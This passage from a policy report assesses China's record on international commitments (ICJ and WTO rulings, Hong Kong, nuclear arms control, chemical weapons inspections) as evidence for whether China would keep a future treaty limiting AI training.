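Other great powers have behaved in much the same way. Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for supporting the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point in 1984 and then stopped taking part in the case. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. Congress approved another $100 million for the rebels that year, and the United States vetoed a Security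 Council resolution calling for compliance with the ruling. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, under a government friendlier to Washington. Russia boycotted an arbitration over a Greenpeace ship it had seized in 2013, though it paid €2.7 million to settle the dispute in 2019. In March 2022 it ignored an ICJ order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

The award is therefore poor evidence that China is less reliable than its rivals, though it is better evidence that China would defy an arbitrator who ordered it to shut down an AI laboratory. The Nicaragua case gives China equal reason to expect the United States to do the same.

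### The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

No tribunal has ruled on Hong Kong. Britain handed the territory over in 1997 under the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty. China stated in it that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence. The territory would have its own legislature, independent courts with the power of final judgment, and freedom of speech, the press and assembly. Its own government would keep public order, and its social and economic systems would stay unchanged for 50 years. The treaty has no clause on settling disputes, and the joint committee the two governments set up to discuss its implementation closed in 2000.

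On 30 June 2020, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress passed a national security law for Hong Kong after a year of mass protests there, bypassing Hong Kong's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with sentences of up to life in prison. It sets up a mainland security office beyond the jurisdiction of Hong Kong's courts and allows mainland courts to try some cases. The police soon began arresting protesters and activists under it. Britain called the law a clear and serious breach of the Sino-British Joint Declaration. In March 2021, after Beijing decided to overhaul Hong Kong's elections, Britain declared China to be in continuing non-compliance with the treaty.

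Beijing has offered two defences. The first is that national security is the central government's responsibility throughout China, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security law required by its constitutional text, the Basic Law. This is a dispute about what the commitments mean, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but the defence is hard to reconcile with mainland trials and the promise of final judgment in Hong Kong. The second defence goes much further. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance, and in 2020 the ministry said that the policies in it were China's own and not a commitment to Britain. If a government can reclassify its promises like this after the other side has done its part, their wording hardly matters.

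China left Hong Kong's separate system largely in place for more than two decades, then acted against it when mass protests made it look dangerous to the Communist Party. Better verification would not have helped, because Beijing published the 2020 national security law openly. American sanctions on the officials responsible did not get the law repealed, and Britain had nothing left to withhold because it had given up the territory 23 years earlier. Under an AI agreement that let either country resume training if the other did, both would have something to withhold for as long as the agreement lasted.

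## Court records: China's disputes at the World Trade Organization

China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and rejected the result. At the WTO, it takes part in disputes, usually loses, and in most cases then changes the measure that the judges ruled against. Outsiders can follow each step because governments file their complaints publicly, panels explain their rulings, and the loser has to report to the other members on what it has done in response.

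### What China accepted in 2001

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, on harsher terms than the founding members. Most members may tax their exports, but China promised to give up export taxes on all but 84 listed products. The WTO's judges later held that China could not use conservation or public health to justify taxes that broke this promise, although members can use both to justify breaking most other trade rules.

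Other governments could also restrict a surge of Chinese imports by proving only "market disruption", a lower standard than the serious injury they had to prove to restrict imports from one another. For years, WTO committees reviewed China's progress under a procedure created for China alone. According to *Monitor With No Teeth*, the procedure grew out of doubts about whether Beijing could comply after handing so much power to provincial and local governments.

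Some of China's promises were very broad. It promised that state-owned firms would trade "based solely on commercial considerations", that market forces would set prices in every sector, and that officials would not demand technology from foreign companies in return for permission to invest.

One of the terms let other countries disregard Chinese prices when calculating anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell abroad too cheaply), on the ground that China was not a market economy. China understood that this right would lapse after fifteen years, in December 2016, but the United States and the European Union (EU) went on treating it as a non-market economy. China filed complaints against both, then let the American case drop and suspended the European one, so no panel published a ruling. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* (Zhou 2023) concludes from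 the limited negotiating record that the two sides had agreed to end the right after fifteen years, whether or not China had become a market economy by then. If so, China's partners broke one of the promises they had made in return for China's.

### How a dispute runs

A case begins when one government asks another for consultations. If talks fail, the complainant can demand a panel, usually of three trade specialists, which decides whether the disputed measure breaks the rules. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. Under the GATT, a government in a dispute could block the panel's decision, as the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements* explains. A WTO ruling, by contrast, takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

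The loser then has a "reasonable period of time", normally no more than 15 months, to change its measure. If the two sides disagree about whether it has done so, a compliance panel decides. If the complainant is still dissatisfied, it may ask the WTO for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the amount of trade the complainant is losing.

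All these remedies apply only to future conduct. The losing government has to end the violation, but it does not have to refund illegal duties or compensate the exporters who paid them. Suppose an illegal tax is worth $100 million a year to a country's factories and a case takes three and a half years from complaint to compliance. Even if the government complies on time, the country keeps $350 million of benefit and pays no penalty.

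China's charge on imported car parts lasted roughly that long. China taxed parts at 25 percent, instead of the normal 10, if they arrived as kits for building a complete vehicle. The WTO adopted a ruling against the charge in January 2009, and China repealed it by the end of August, as Lester and Zhu (2018) record in *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It*. By then, Zhou notes, China's car industry had become the second largest in the world by output. The charge cannot have been the only reason for that growth, but China had little reason to regret the delay in repealing it.

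The appeals stage no longer works, because the United States repeatedly blocked the appointment of judges until the Appellate Body had too few left to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now "appeal into the void", which leaves the ruling unenforceable. The United States and the EU have both done this, and so did China after a panel upheld American restrictions on Chinese solar panels.

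The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined them, so neither it nor China can count on a binding ruling against the other. Even so, governments filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019, and six of them concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026).

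### China's score beside the American and European ones

The first row of the table comes from *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026), which counts complaints up to 12 September 2025. The second row divides those totals by each member's years in the WTO.

| | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints against it | 53 | 165 | 98 |
| Complaints per year of membership | 2.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
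| Compliance panels it lost (examples) | electrical steel, chicken | cotton subsidies, meat labels | bananas, Airbus subsidies |
| Retaliation authorised by 2025 | none | several cases, including cotton subsidies and anti-dumping methods | bananas, hormone-treated beef, Airbus subsidies |

China does well when judged by the number of complaints, but that number is a poor measure of how often a country breaks the rules. Comerma concludes from earlier research that governments tend to file when the injured industry is concentrated enough to lobby, and when they have the lawyers and economic weight to make a case worthwhile. Small countries that depend on the Chinese market may therefore put up with breaches that the United States would take to a panel. The United States brought 23 of the complaints against China, and the EU brought 13.

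A count of complaints also includes some measures more than once. By October 2021 China had faced 47 complaints about 34 separate matters. Zhou found that 27 of these matters had ended, 15 through a settlement and 12 after China acted on a ruling. Six were still in litigation, and one had lapsed.

Twenty of the 27 cases did not involve anti-dumping or anti-subsidy duties, and Zhou found only one major failure to comply among them. It came in the hardest case, an American complaint about the state's control over imports of books, music and films. Chinese officials had long considered this control essential to censorship. China nevertheless opened the import business for books and recordings to other firms, although the censors kept their powers over content. It did not open film importing to other firms, but agreed to let in more American films.

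The United States and the EU have also failed for years to carry out some rulings against them. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) shows that both were still filing status reports on old defeats that month. The United States had by then filed more than 240 reports on a copyright case it lost in 2000. It also reported that month on a case about anti-dumping methods it had used against China, according to World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India*. China won that case, and in 2019 the WTO allowed it to retaliate against about $3.6 billion of American trade a year.

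### Rare earths, 2012–2015

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. Around 2010 China produced more than 90 percent of the world's supply. The government set a yearly quota on exports and taxed them. In 2010 it cut the quota by about 40 percent, and prices abroad rose several-fold. Factories inside China could buy the same metals for much less, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to move there.

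The United States, the EU and Japan filed a complaint in March 2012 that also covered tungsten and molybdenum. China answered that its restrictions protected the environment and conserved a finite resource. In March 2014 the panel ruled against China. It found that the export taxes broke China's 2001 promise, and that China could not defend them on environmental grounds. China could use conservation to defend the quotas, but the panel found that their real purpose was industrial policy. The Appellate Body upheld the result in August.

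China abolished the quotas on 1 January 2015 and the taxes on 1 May, a day before its deadline. It did this even though the government had called the metals strategic and many people, including Zhou, thought the ruling on the taxes was unreasonably rigid.

However, the restrictions had lasted for about three years after the complaint, and China paid nothing for those years. The restrictions had also lost much of their value before China lifted them. Prices had collapsed after 2011 as buyers found substitutes and mines opened in other countries, and Chinese exporters were no longer using the whole quota. Zhou adds that abolishing the restrictions suited Beijing's plans for reforming the industry. By the time China complied, the obligation was therefore what Downs and colleagues would call shallower, meaning that it required less change from what China would have done anyway.

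The ruling also covered only the metals named in the complaint. In 2016 the United States and the EU had to file new complaints about similar restrictions on other raw materials. China quickly removed these too, but it renews export quotas and taxes every year and can easily bring them back. It has since gone back to using rare earths as leverage in negotiations, and its 2025 and 2026 supply promises are not based on any ruling.

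### Electrical steel and patent lawsuits

China has been slowest to comply in disputes over anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties. In April 2010 it imposed both on American grain-oriented electrical steel, which is used in power transformers. The United States filed a complaint that September, and in 2012 the WTO found serious flaws in the investigation behind the duties. China's commerce ministry investigated again and kept the duties in place with new reasoning. The United States won again before a compliance panel in July 2015. By then the duties had expired on schedule after five years.

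Duties on American chicken lasted from 2010 until February 2018 in much the same way. Zhou finds that Chinese duties of this kind have usually stayed in force for close to their normal term or longer. They remain in force during a new investigation, and only another panel can establish whether that investigation was adequate. He does not think this is unique to China. The United States kept using "zeroing", a way of calculating dumping that leaves out the sales that would lower the result, despite a series of rulings against it.

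The most recent dispute concerned China's unpublished policy on anti-suit injunctions, which are court orders that forbid a company to pursue a lawsuit elsewhere. Chinese courts issued worldwide injunctions against owners of patents that phone makers must use to meet mobile standards, and threatened heavy fines for violations. The owners could not defend their patents in European courts while the orders stood. The EU began a WTO case on 18 February 2022, according to *EU v China*, an account by the law firm Dacheng.

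The first panel faulted China on transparency but rejected much of the EU's case. On 21 July 2025 the appeal arbitrators reversed the panel on three issues, upheld it on four and gave China 90 days to comply, Ghosh reported for Reuters. According to van Engelen and Vade's *WTO Arbitration* (2026), the arbitrators treated China's unwritten policy as a general rule that would apply to future cases, and held that WTO members must not frustrate one another's systems for protecting patents. In *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026), the South Centre, a research body for developing countries, argues that the arbitrators departed from the established reading of the patent rules and that this could threaten national autonomy.

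China says it has complied anyway. On 1 April 2026 it announced the end of the policy, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission welcomes announcement of China's anti-suit injunction policy being withdrawn*. As proof it cited a notice that its Supreme People's Court had issued on 23 September 2025, within the 90 days. EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026) adds that people outside China could not open the notice online at first. The European Commission plans to keep watching because the policy was unwritten and could return without a written record.

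China responded very differently in the South China Sea case, where it also objected to how arbitrators had read a treaty. At the WTO, it had agreed to this particular appeal procedure and uses it itself. A defeat over patents is also far less damaging to China than one over territory.

### The letter and the spirit

Accusations that China "cheats" at the WTO usually conflate two questions, as the Cato Institute's *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations* points out. One is whether China obeys rulings against it. The other is whether it meets its WTO obligations in general, including those that nobody has challenged before a panel.

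Scholars disagree mostly about what counts as compliance with a ruling. Webster (2013), in *Paper Compliance*, finds a strong record and real reform of Chinese law, but argues that much of the compliance is on paper, because amending a law does not guarantee that anything else changes. For example, in 2012 a panel found that China had broken promises to open its card payments business to foreign companies. Zhou lists the case as implemented because China revised its regulations, even though no foreign company had a licence to process domestic card payments until American Express obtained one in 2020.

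Zhou accepts that China does only what a ruling strictly requires. He considers this normal for an experienced litigant, and rates China's record outside anti-dumping and anti-subsidy cases above those of the other major members. He also concedes that China tends to comply where a change fits its own economic plans. The compliance is still real, but this makes it weaker evidence that China will follow rulings that go against its interests.

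The American government is mainly concerned with the second question. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reports to Congress on China every year. An earlier edition called China's record "poor" and accused it of "violating, disregarding and evading" the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Predatory Chinese Trade Practices May Require Extra-WTO Responses, USTR Says*. When the office released its 2024 report, Katherine Tai, who led it under President Biden, complained that China's state-directed economy "runs counter to the norms and principles embodied in the WTO" (USTR 2025). A panel can only apply rules, however, not norms and principles. The latest edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), again covers industrial plans, state-owned firms, subsidies and excess capacity at length. Since 2023 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM)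 has responded with its own yearly report on American compliance, and it used the 2025 release to accuse the United States of trade bullying and double standards.

The legal scholar Mark Wu made a more careful version of the American argument in *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* (2016). He accepted that China had willingly complied when it lost, but he worried about disputes that the rules did not fit. WTO law limits subsidies only if a government or a "public body" grants them. The negotiators who wrote it did not have in mind an economy where the state owns the big banks and the largest industrial firms, and the Communist Party picks their managers. If a state bank lends cheaply to a state steelmaker, a complainant may struggle to prove that the government gave a subsidy.

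Zhou thinks critics have given up on the rules too early. Complainants have used the rules to make China abolish subsidies for exporters of "famous brand" goods and for makers of wind turbines. Importing countries have also managed to classify Chinese state banks as public bodies when setting anti-subsidy duties. Above all, by 2021 no government had brought a case under China's broad promises of 2001 that market forces would set prices and that state firms would act commercially. Critics may be right that China has broken these promises, but no panel has ruled on the question.

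Other members could bring cases against China more easily if it disclosed more. Every WTO member must notify the others of its subsidies, including their amounts and purposes. China sent its first notification in 2006, more than four years after joining, and left out provincial and local subsidies until 2016. In 2011 the United States used a rule that lets members report one another, and listed about 200 programmes that China had not declared. China said that its 2019 notification was complete, but in 2021 WTO staff still found the information on industrial subsidies badly inadequate. Many other members also report poorly, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency*. But China's gaps matter more, because its subsidies affect so many markets and so much of the money passes through state firms.

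Some breaches leave a complainant with nothing to challenge. In 2020 Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned importers, informally, to stop buying Australian coal. Australia could see the ships waiting but had no decree to put before a panel. The EU did prove an unwritten policy in the patent case, but it could produce the court orders that carried the policy out. China's good record of complying with rulings therefore covers only cases in which a complainant identified a measure, tied it to a specific duty and won. In an AI agreement, a duty to develop AI responsibly would be too vague to support such a case. A duty to keep training runs below a stated number of operations would be specific enough, if other governments could find the runs.

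## Diplomatic record: China's refusal of nuclear limits and of transparency

No treaty has ever limited how many nuclear weapons China may have, so China has no record of keeping or breaking such a limit. The evidence is its public refusals since 2019 and the reasons Chinese officials gave for them. A refusal is good evidence of what a government will not sign at the time. The stated reasons are weaker evidence, because diplomats choose reasons that sound good abroad.

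### From Trump's proposal to Shenzhen

In May 2019 President Trump said he had discussed a three-way nuclear agreement with Russia and China, and that the Chinese "very much would like to be a part of that deal". Three days later a Chinese spokesman denied it and ruled out any negotiation on three-way nuclear disarmament (CNN, 2019). That November China said the precondition for such a treaty did not exist (CGTN, *China says it's not joining a trilateral arms control treaty*, 2019).

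The United States and Russia met without China in Vienna in June 2020, and the American side drew attention to its absence. Two weeks later Fu Cong, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, told journalists that China would join the next day if the Americans would "come down to the Chinese level". He added that he knew this would not happen, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

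China and the United States held one round of nuclear consultations, in November 2023. American officials asked for more openness about Chinese forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war. *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the talks made little progress. In 2024 China suspended them in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. This broke no agreement, but it shows that China will give up talks on nuclear risk to protest about another issue. The United States acted similarly when it broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

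New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. It had limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Trump administration let it lapse partly because it did not want limits that left China free to build. China's refusal to accept limits helped to end those on the two larger nuclear powers, although they could have kept them without China.

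On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which China had already endorsed in 2022. The declaration contained no limits on weapons, and Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that it set no deadline or format for the talks. Still, China had now agreed to three-way talks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi even asked for a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, but the declaration did not create one.

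Xi also left out China's usual condition that the larger powers make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This omission alone is weak evidence of a change in policy. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports that a month earlier, China's disarmament ambassador told the UN that the state with the largest arsenal must make "drastic and substantive reductions". He seems to have meant the United States, though Russia has more warheads. On 23 November a Chinese spokesman would not say whether the three leaders planned to meet again, according to ABC Color's *China evita confirmar nuevas cumbres con EE.UU. y Rusia* (2026).

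### China's stated reasons

China's fullest official statement on nuclear limits is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025. It was the government's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It puts the duty to disarm on the countries with the largest arsenals and says their cuts should be verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says other nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but does not define "ripe", so China can decide for itself when the larger powers have cut enough.

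China may be asking for less than it did in 2020, when Fu asked for equality. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. That would leave the United States with roughly 1,700, almost three times as many as China. But this is Trump's loose retelling of a private conversation, and no Chinese document mentions the offer.

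As an alternative to limits on the number of nuclear weapons, China proposes a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China sent the other four a draft in January 1994 and raised the idea again in July 2024. ECFR notes that critics call such a promise unenforceable. Inspectors would have nothing to count, and a government could comply for decades while preparing to strike first.

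No first use has been China's declared policy since its first nuclear test in 1964, so a no-first-use treaty would require little change from China. It would require much more from the United States, which keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first to protect its allies. A cap at present numbers would require more of China, which has been expanding its stockpile, than of the United States, which has not. Each government favours a treaty that is shallow for itself and deep for the other, in the terms Downs and colleagues use for how much a treaty changes a state's behaviour.

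The white paper treats transparency similarly, saying that each country should disclose what it chooses and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. By that standard China considers itself very open, because it has announced that it will never strike first. American officials, by contrast, want to know how many weapons China has and what they can do. Gallagher, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, thinks this is a real difference in outlook and not just an excuse. She argues in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) that Chinese officials put more weight on the general state of a relationship than on the details of a contract.

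She also finds that Chinese experts consider verification essential to a binding treaty, even though they resist disclosure outside one. In the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, China accepted that the treaty needed both a monitoring network and on-site inspections. Its silence about its arsenal therefore does not prove that it would refuse inspections under an AI treaty.

### Why a small force hides

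A country that promises never to strike first needs weapons that can survive an attack and hit back. If it has few of them, their survival depends largely on secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 long-range missiles, and that an enemy who knows where a missile is can destroy it 95 percent of the time. If the enemy knows all 20 locations, one missile survives on average, and the probability that none survives is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 percent. A reckless enemy might accept those odds. If the country keeps five of the missiles hidden, at least those five survive.

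Even the total number of missiles is worth hiding, because an enemy that has found 20 can attack with some confidence if it knows there are only 20, but not if there might be 25.

Secrecy matters much less with a larger force. If the country has 320 missiles and the enemy knows where every one is, 16 survive on average, and the probability that none survives is less than one in ten million. This calculation treats each shot as independent, so it overstates the defender's security if a single failure, such as the loss of its command system, could disable many missiles at once. Good missile defences might also stop most of the 16. But a country with hundreds of missiles can clearly risk revealing more than a country with 20.

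Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that commercial satellite images have revealed that China is building 320 missile silos in three fields. China can no longer hide the silos themselves, but outsiders do not know how many of them hold missiles. China's six ballistic missile submarines, which are much harder to find than silos, have also reportedly begun continuous patrols.

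### The argument against the build-up

China publishes no count of its warheads, so every figure is an outside estimate. The table's estimates for 2019 come from Wu (2019). Those for 2023 come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as reported by the Cyprus Mail, and those for 2026 come from the Council on Foreign Relations, as reported in *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an article on the Polish defence website Portal Obronny. They leave out retired warheads that await dismantling.

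| Year | China | United States | Russia | American warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290 | 3,800 | 4,350 | 13 |
| 2023 | 410 | 3,708 | no figure given | 9 |
| 2026 | 600 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 6 |

In October 2020 Fu called pressure on China to negotiate "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" because the American arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's, according to CGTN's *Fu Cong* (2020). He could only reach 20 by counting retired American warheads. On the figures in the table, the ratio was then about 13, and it has since halved. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, which would bring the ratio below four if the American stockpile stayed the same. China's arsenal would still be much smaller, but the difference would be a weaker reason for staying out of talks than it was in 2020.

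The growth of China's arsenal may have slowed. Wu gives 600 warheads for 2025, and estimates at the time of the Shenzhen summit were still about 600 or slightly more. This could reflect a real pause or estimates that nobody had updated.

Chinese officials already described the country's nuclear arsenal as a minimum when it had fewer than half as many warheads as it has now, and they still do. In June 2026 the defence ministry said that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and does not take part in any arms race, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026). Officials give no number for this minimum, so growth in the arsenal cannot contradict the claim.

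The build-up may be defensive. American missile defences and more accurate weapons could leave China unable to retaliate, so it needs more missiles to be sure that some get through. Rust (2025) takes this view in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He points out that the white paper lists missile penetration, early warning and survival among the abilities China is improving, while President Trump is building a missile shield called the Golden Dome. He adds that a sudden end to Chinese secrecy might be a bad sign, because it could mean that China was giving up its defensive posture.

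Other scholars think the motive is partly political. Leveringhaus (2025) argues that under Xi the Communist Party has given nuclear weapons greater national and social value than ever before. If so, China might keep building even after its forces could survive a first strike. In 2019 Gallagher explained why China, confident that it could retaliate, had not yet made a major build-up. Its stockpile has since doubled, which makes her account less convincing on this point.

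If secrecy were only a way to protect a small force, it should loosen as the force grows. Wu thinks it should, and urges Beijing to do more to reassure other countries. But he also reports that China's nuclear establishment still worries about whether its forces would survive, given American plans. The white paper, published two months after his article, contained no concessions on numbers or locations. A year later, China agreed to the dialogue at Shenzhen. This record is roughly what one would expect if the argument from survival were sincere and Chinese planners were cautious, but it also fits a China that wanted to keep its options open until it had caught up.

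### The critics' reading

Many American officials and analysts believe that China treats arms control as a contest in which the stronger side tries to constrain the weaker, and that it avoids limits while it is the weaker side. Gallagher quotes Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official early in the first Trump administration, who called China "uninterested in meaningful steps" to reduce nuclear risk, and Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, who accused it of free-riding. Portal Obronny applies the same reading to Shenzhen, arguing that a dialogue without verification gives China equal standing and time to build while requiring it only to talk.

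Wu partly agrees, writing that the main objective of China's arms control policy has been to protect its military modernisation, and that Beijing has often seen arms control as a tool for restraining China. He traces this view largely to nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring China into the Partial Test Ban Treaty before it had nuclear weapons. By the time China signed the CTBT in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. Chinese officials concluded that the leading powers ban an activity once they have done as much of it as they need.

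Wu and the critics therefore agree on much of what China does, but disagree about whether it is catching up to feel safe or to compete. China's refusals don't show which motive it has, because a government with either one would have rejected a cap that fixed it at a large disadvantage.

A different offer might help distinguish these explanations. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, cited by ECFR, thinks China is unlikely to exceed the old New START limit of 700 deployed launchers even if it loads every launcher it has. A three-way promise to stay below 700 would therefore require almost no restraint from China for now. If China refused even that, fear of a permanent disadvantage would be a poor explanation, and the critics would have a stronger case. Acceptance would prove less, since the limit would demand so little.

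Chinese specialists do not all defend the official line. In June 2026 a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai called for the United States, Russia and China to hold bilateral talks on making their nuclear forces more transparent (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

### Notice of missile launches

China has been more forthcoming about missile tests. A missile in flight can look like the start of an attack, so governments sometimes warn each other before a launch. China has a binding agreement with Russia to give such warnings for ballistic missiles and space rockets. It has no such agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington and other governments before its last two launches into the Pacific.

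In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile from land. Analysts think it belonged to the DF-31 family, according to Soha's *Vụ thử tên lửa đạn đạo từ tàu ngầm hạt nhân* (2026). On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a second missile, according to Guo and Liang's *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026). Lewis thinks it was probably a JL-3, a new missile that China had paraded in Beijing the year before. ECFR mistakenly describes both missiles as submarine-launched.

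Other governments complained about the notice in 2026. It came shortly before the launch, according to Philenews' *Κίνα* (2026), although Japan had time to ask China to reconsider. Australia's foreign minister said that China's military build-up lacked the transparency the region expected. On 11 August the United States and several other countries told the Conference on Disarmament that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed "standard practices" for advance notice. They cited the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement in which members announce their launches. China has never joined the code, so its short notice did not violate it. A Chinese spokesman dismissed the statement as politically motivated, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

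These notices are evidence against the claim that China has no interest in reducing nuclear risk. But China gives up little by sending them, since they disclose nothing about the size or location of its arsenal, and it decides each time whom to tell and how early. The agreement with Russia is better evidence, because it obliges China to warn a nuclear-armed neighbour that had threatened it with nuclear weapons in 1969. It suggests that China is willing to make binding promises about its missiles to some partners.

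### Refusal, breach and the parallel with AI

China has never accepted a limit on its number of nuclear weapons. Its closest legal obligation is in the NPT, which requires members to pursue negotiations on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race. Refusing three-way talks with the United States and Russia for seven years is arguably inconsistent with that duty. But the duty has no deadline and specifies no forum, and it also binds the United States and Russia, which have let their last arms control treaty expire. An accusation that China cheated on arms control would have to rest on something else, such as the American claim that it secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020.

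The refusals matter more for whether China would join an AI treaty. China trails the United States in advanced AI as it does in warheads, so it would probably apply much the same lesson it drew from the test bans. If American companies had trained the strongest models and Washington then proposed a halt, Chinese officials would recognise the pattern. In the white paper, China already complains that a few countries use a "small yard with high fences" to keep technology from others, a phrase the Biden administration used for its export controls. China might well ask the United States to lift its chip controls, or to cut its own computing power, before accepting any limit.

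How well that objection applies to an AI treaty depends on what the treaty limits. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American lead, much as a freeze on warheads would. A cap on the size of any single training run, as in the MIRI draft, would apply equally to both countries and require whichever was further ahead to give up more. The United States would keep the models it had already trained, however, so the objection would be weaker but would still apply.

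China's case for secrecy is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. Its ability to retaliate against an attack does not depend on hiding data centers, and satellites can find the large ones anyway. But the MIRI draft would let governments attack the hardware of a country that broke the rules, so a Chinese general would see a register of every large cluster of chips as a potential list of targets.

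## Inspection records: weapons treaties and export promises

China broke no promise by refusing nuclear limits, so those refusals cannot support McGuire's judgment that its record of keeping arms control commitments is "poor". The agreements China did enter are a better test. Some give foreign inspectors the right to enter Chinese sites. For others, including the ban on biological weapons and China's promises about exports, outsiders have to rely on intelligence agencies and on what Beijing chooses to disclose.

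### Chemical weapons

China and the United States both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on 25 April 1997. Members may not develop, make or keep chemical weapons. They must declare any past programme and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit commercial chemical plants. China declared that it had once run a small offensive programme and had dismantled it. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that the OPCW had checked this with more than 500 inspections by 2024.

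Five hundred inspections are good evidence that China admits inspectors and that its declarations match what they find. They are much weaker evidence about undeclared sites, because routine inspections go to declared ones. The convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, as the MIRI draft would. The State Department prefers to try diplomacy first, and its account of its dealings with China in 2023 mentions talks but no request for a challenge inspection.

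In 2003 the United States alleged that China had an "advanced" research programme on chemical weapons. By March 2012 the State Department listed no compliance issue for China, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*. Since 2021 the department has said it "cannot certify" China's compliance. Its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) says this is because scientists at a Chinese military institute have expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and because other Chinese organisations study venoms and marine toxins for the military.

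China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, which does not answer the question about military research. In 2021 it had joined Russia, Iran and Syria in opposing a decision by the convention's members that police may not spray such drugs as an aerosol. The four governments argued that the convention permits toxic chemicals for policing and lets each state choose its own methods. Chayes and Chayes would see this as a dispute over unclear wording, but a government with no interest in these drugs as weapons would have had less reason to oppose the decision.

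China has cooperated longest on destroying chemical weapons that Japanese troops left behind. The troops buried or dumped large numbers of chemical shells in China in 1945, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributes more than 2,000 casualties since the war to them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Japan must supply the money, experts and equipment to destroy the shells, and China must let the teams in. By May 2017 searchers had found about 56,000 items, and the OPCW (2017) had verified the destruction of about 46,000. By the end of February 2026 Japan (2026) had declared 183,133 items and destroyed 149,378. It probably helped that destruction chambers with 12 times the capacity of the earlier model began work in October 2022. Much remains to be done, since the 2017 estimate for a single site, Haerbaling in Jilin province, was 330,000 buried items.

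China benefits from every shell that Japan destroys, so cooperating requires little sacrifice. But it has admitted Japanese teams and international inspectors for many years, despite often hostile relations with Tokyo. The delays have been on Japan's side. Japan missed the original deadline of 2007 and, according to the state newspaper China Daily, has missed four deadlines in all. The United States also finished destroying its own stockpile late, in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline.

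### Nuclear safeguards and the northern border

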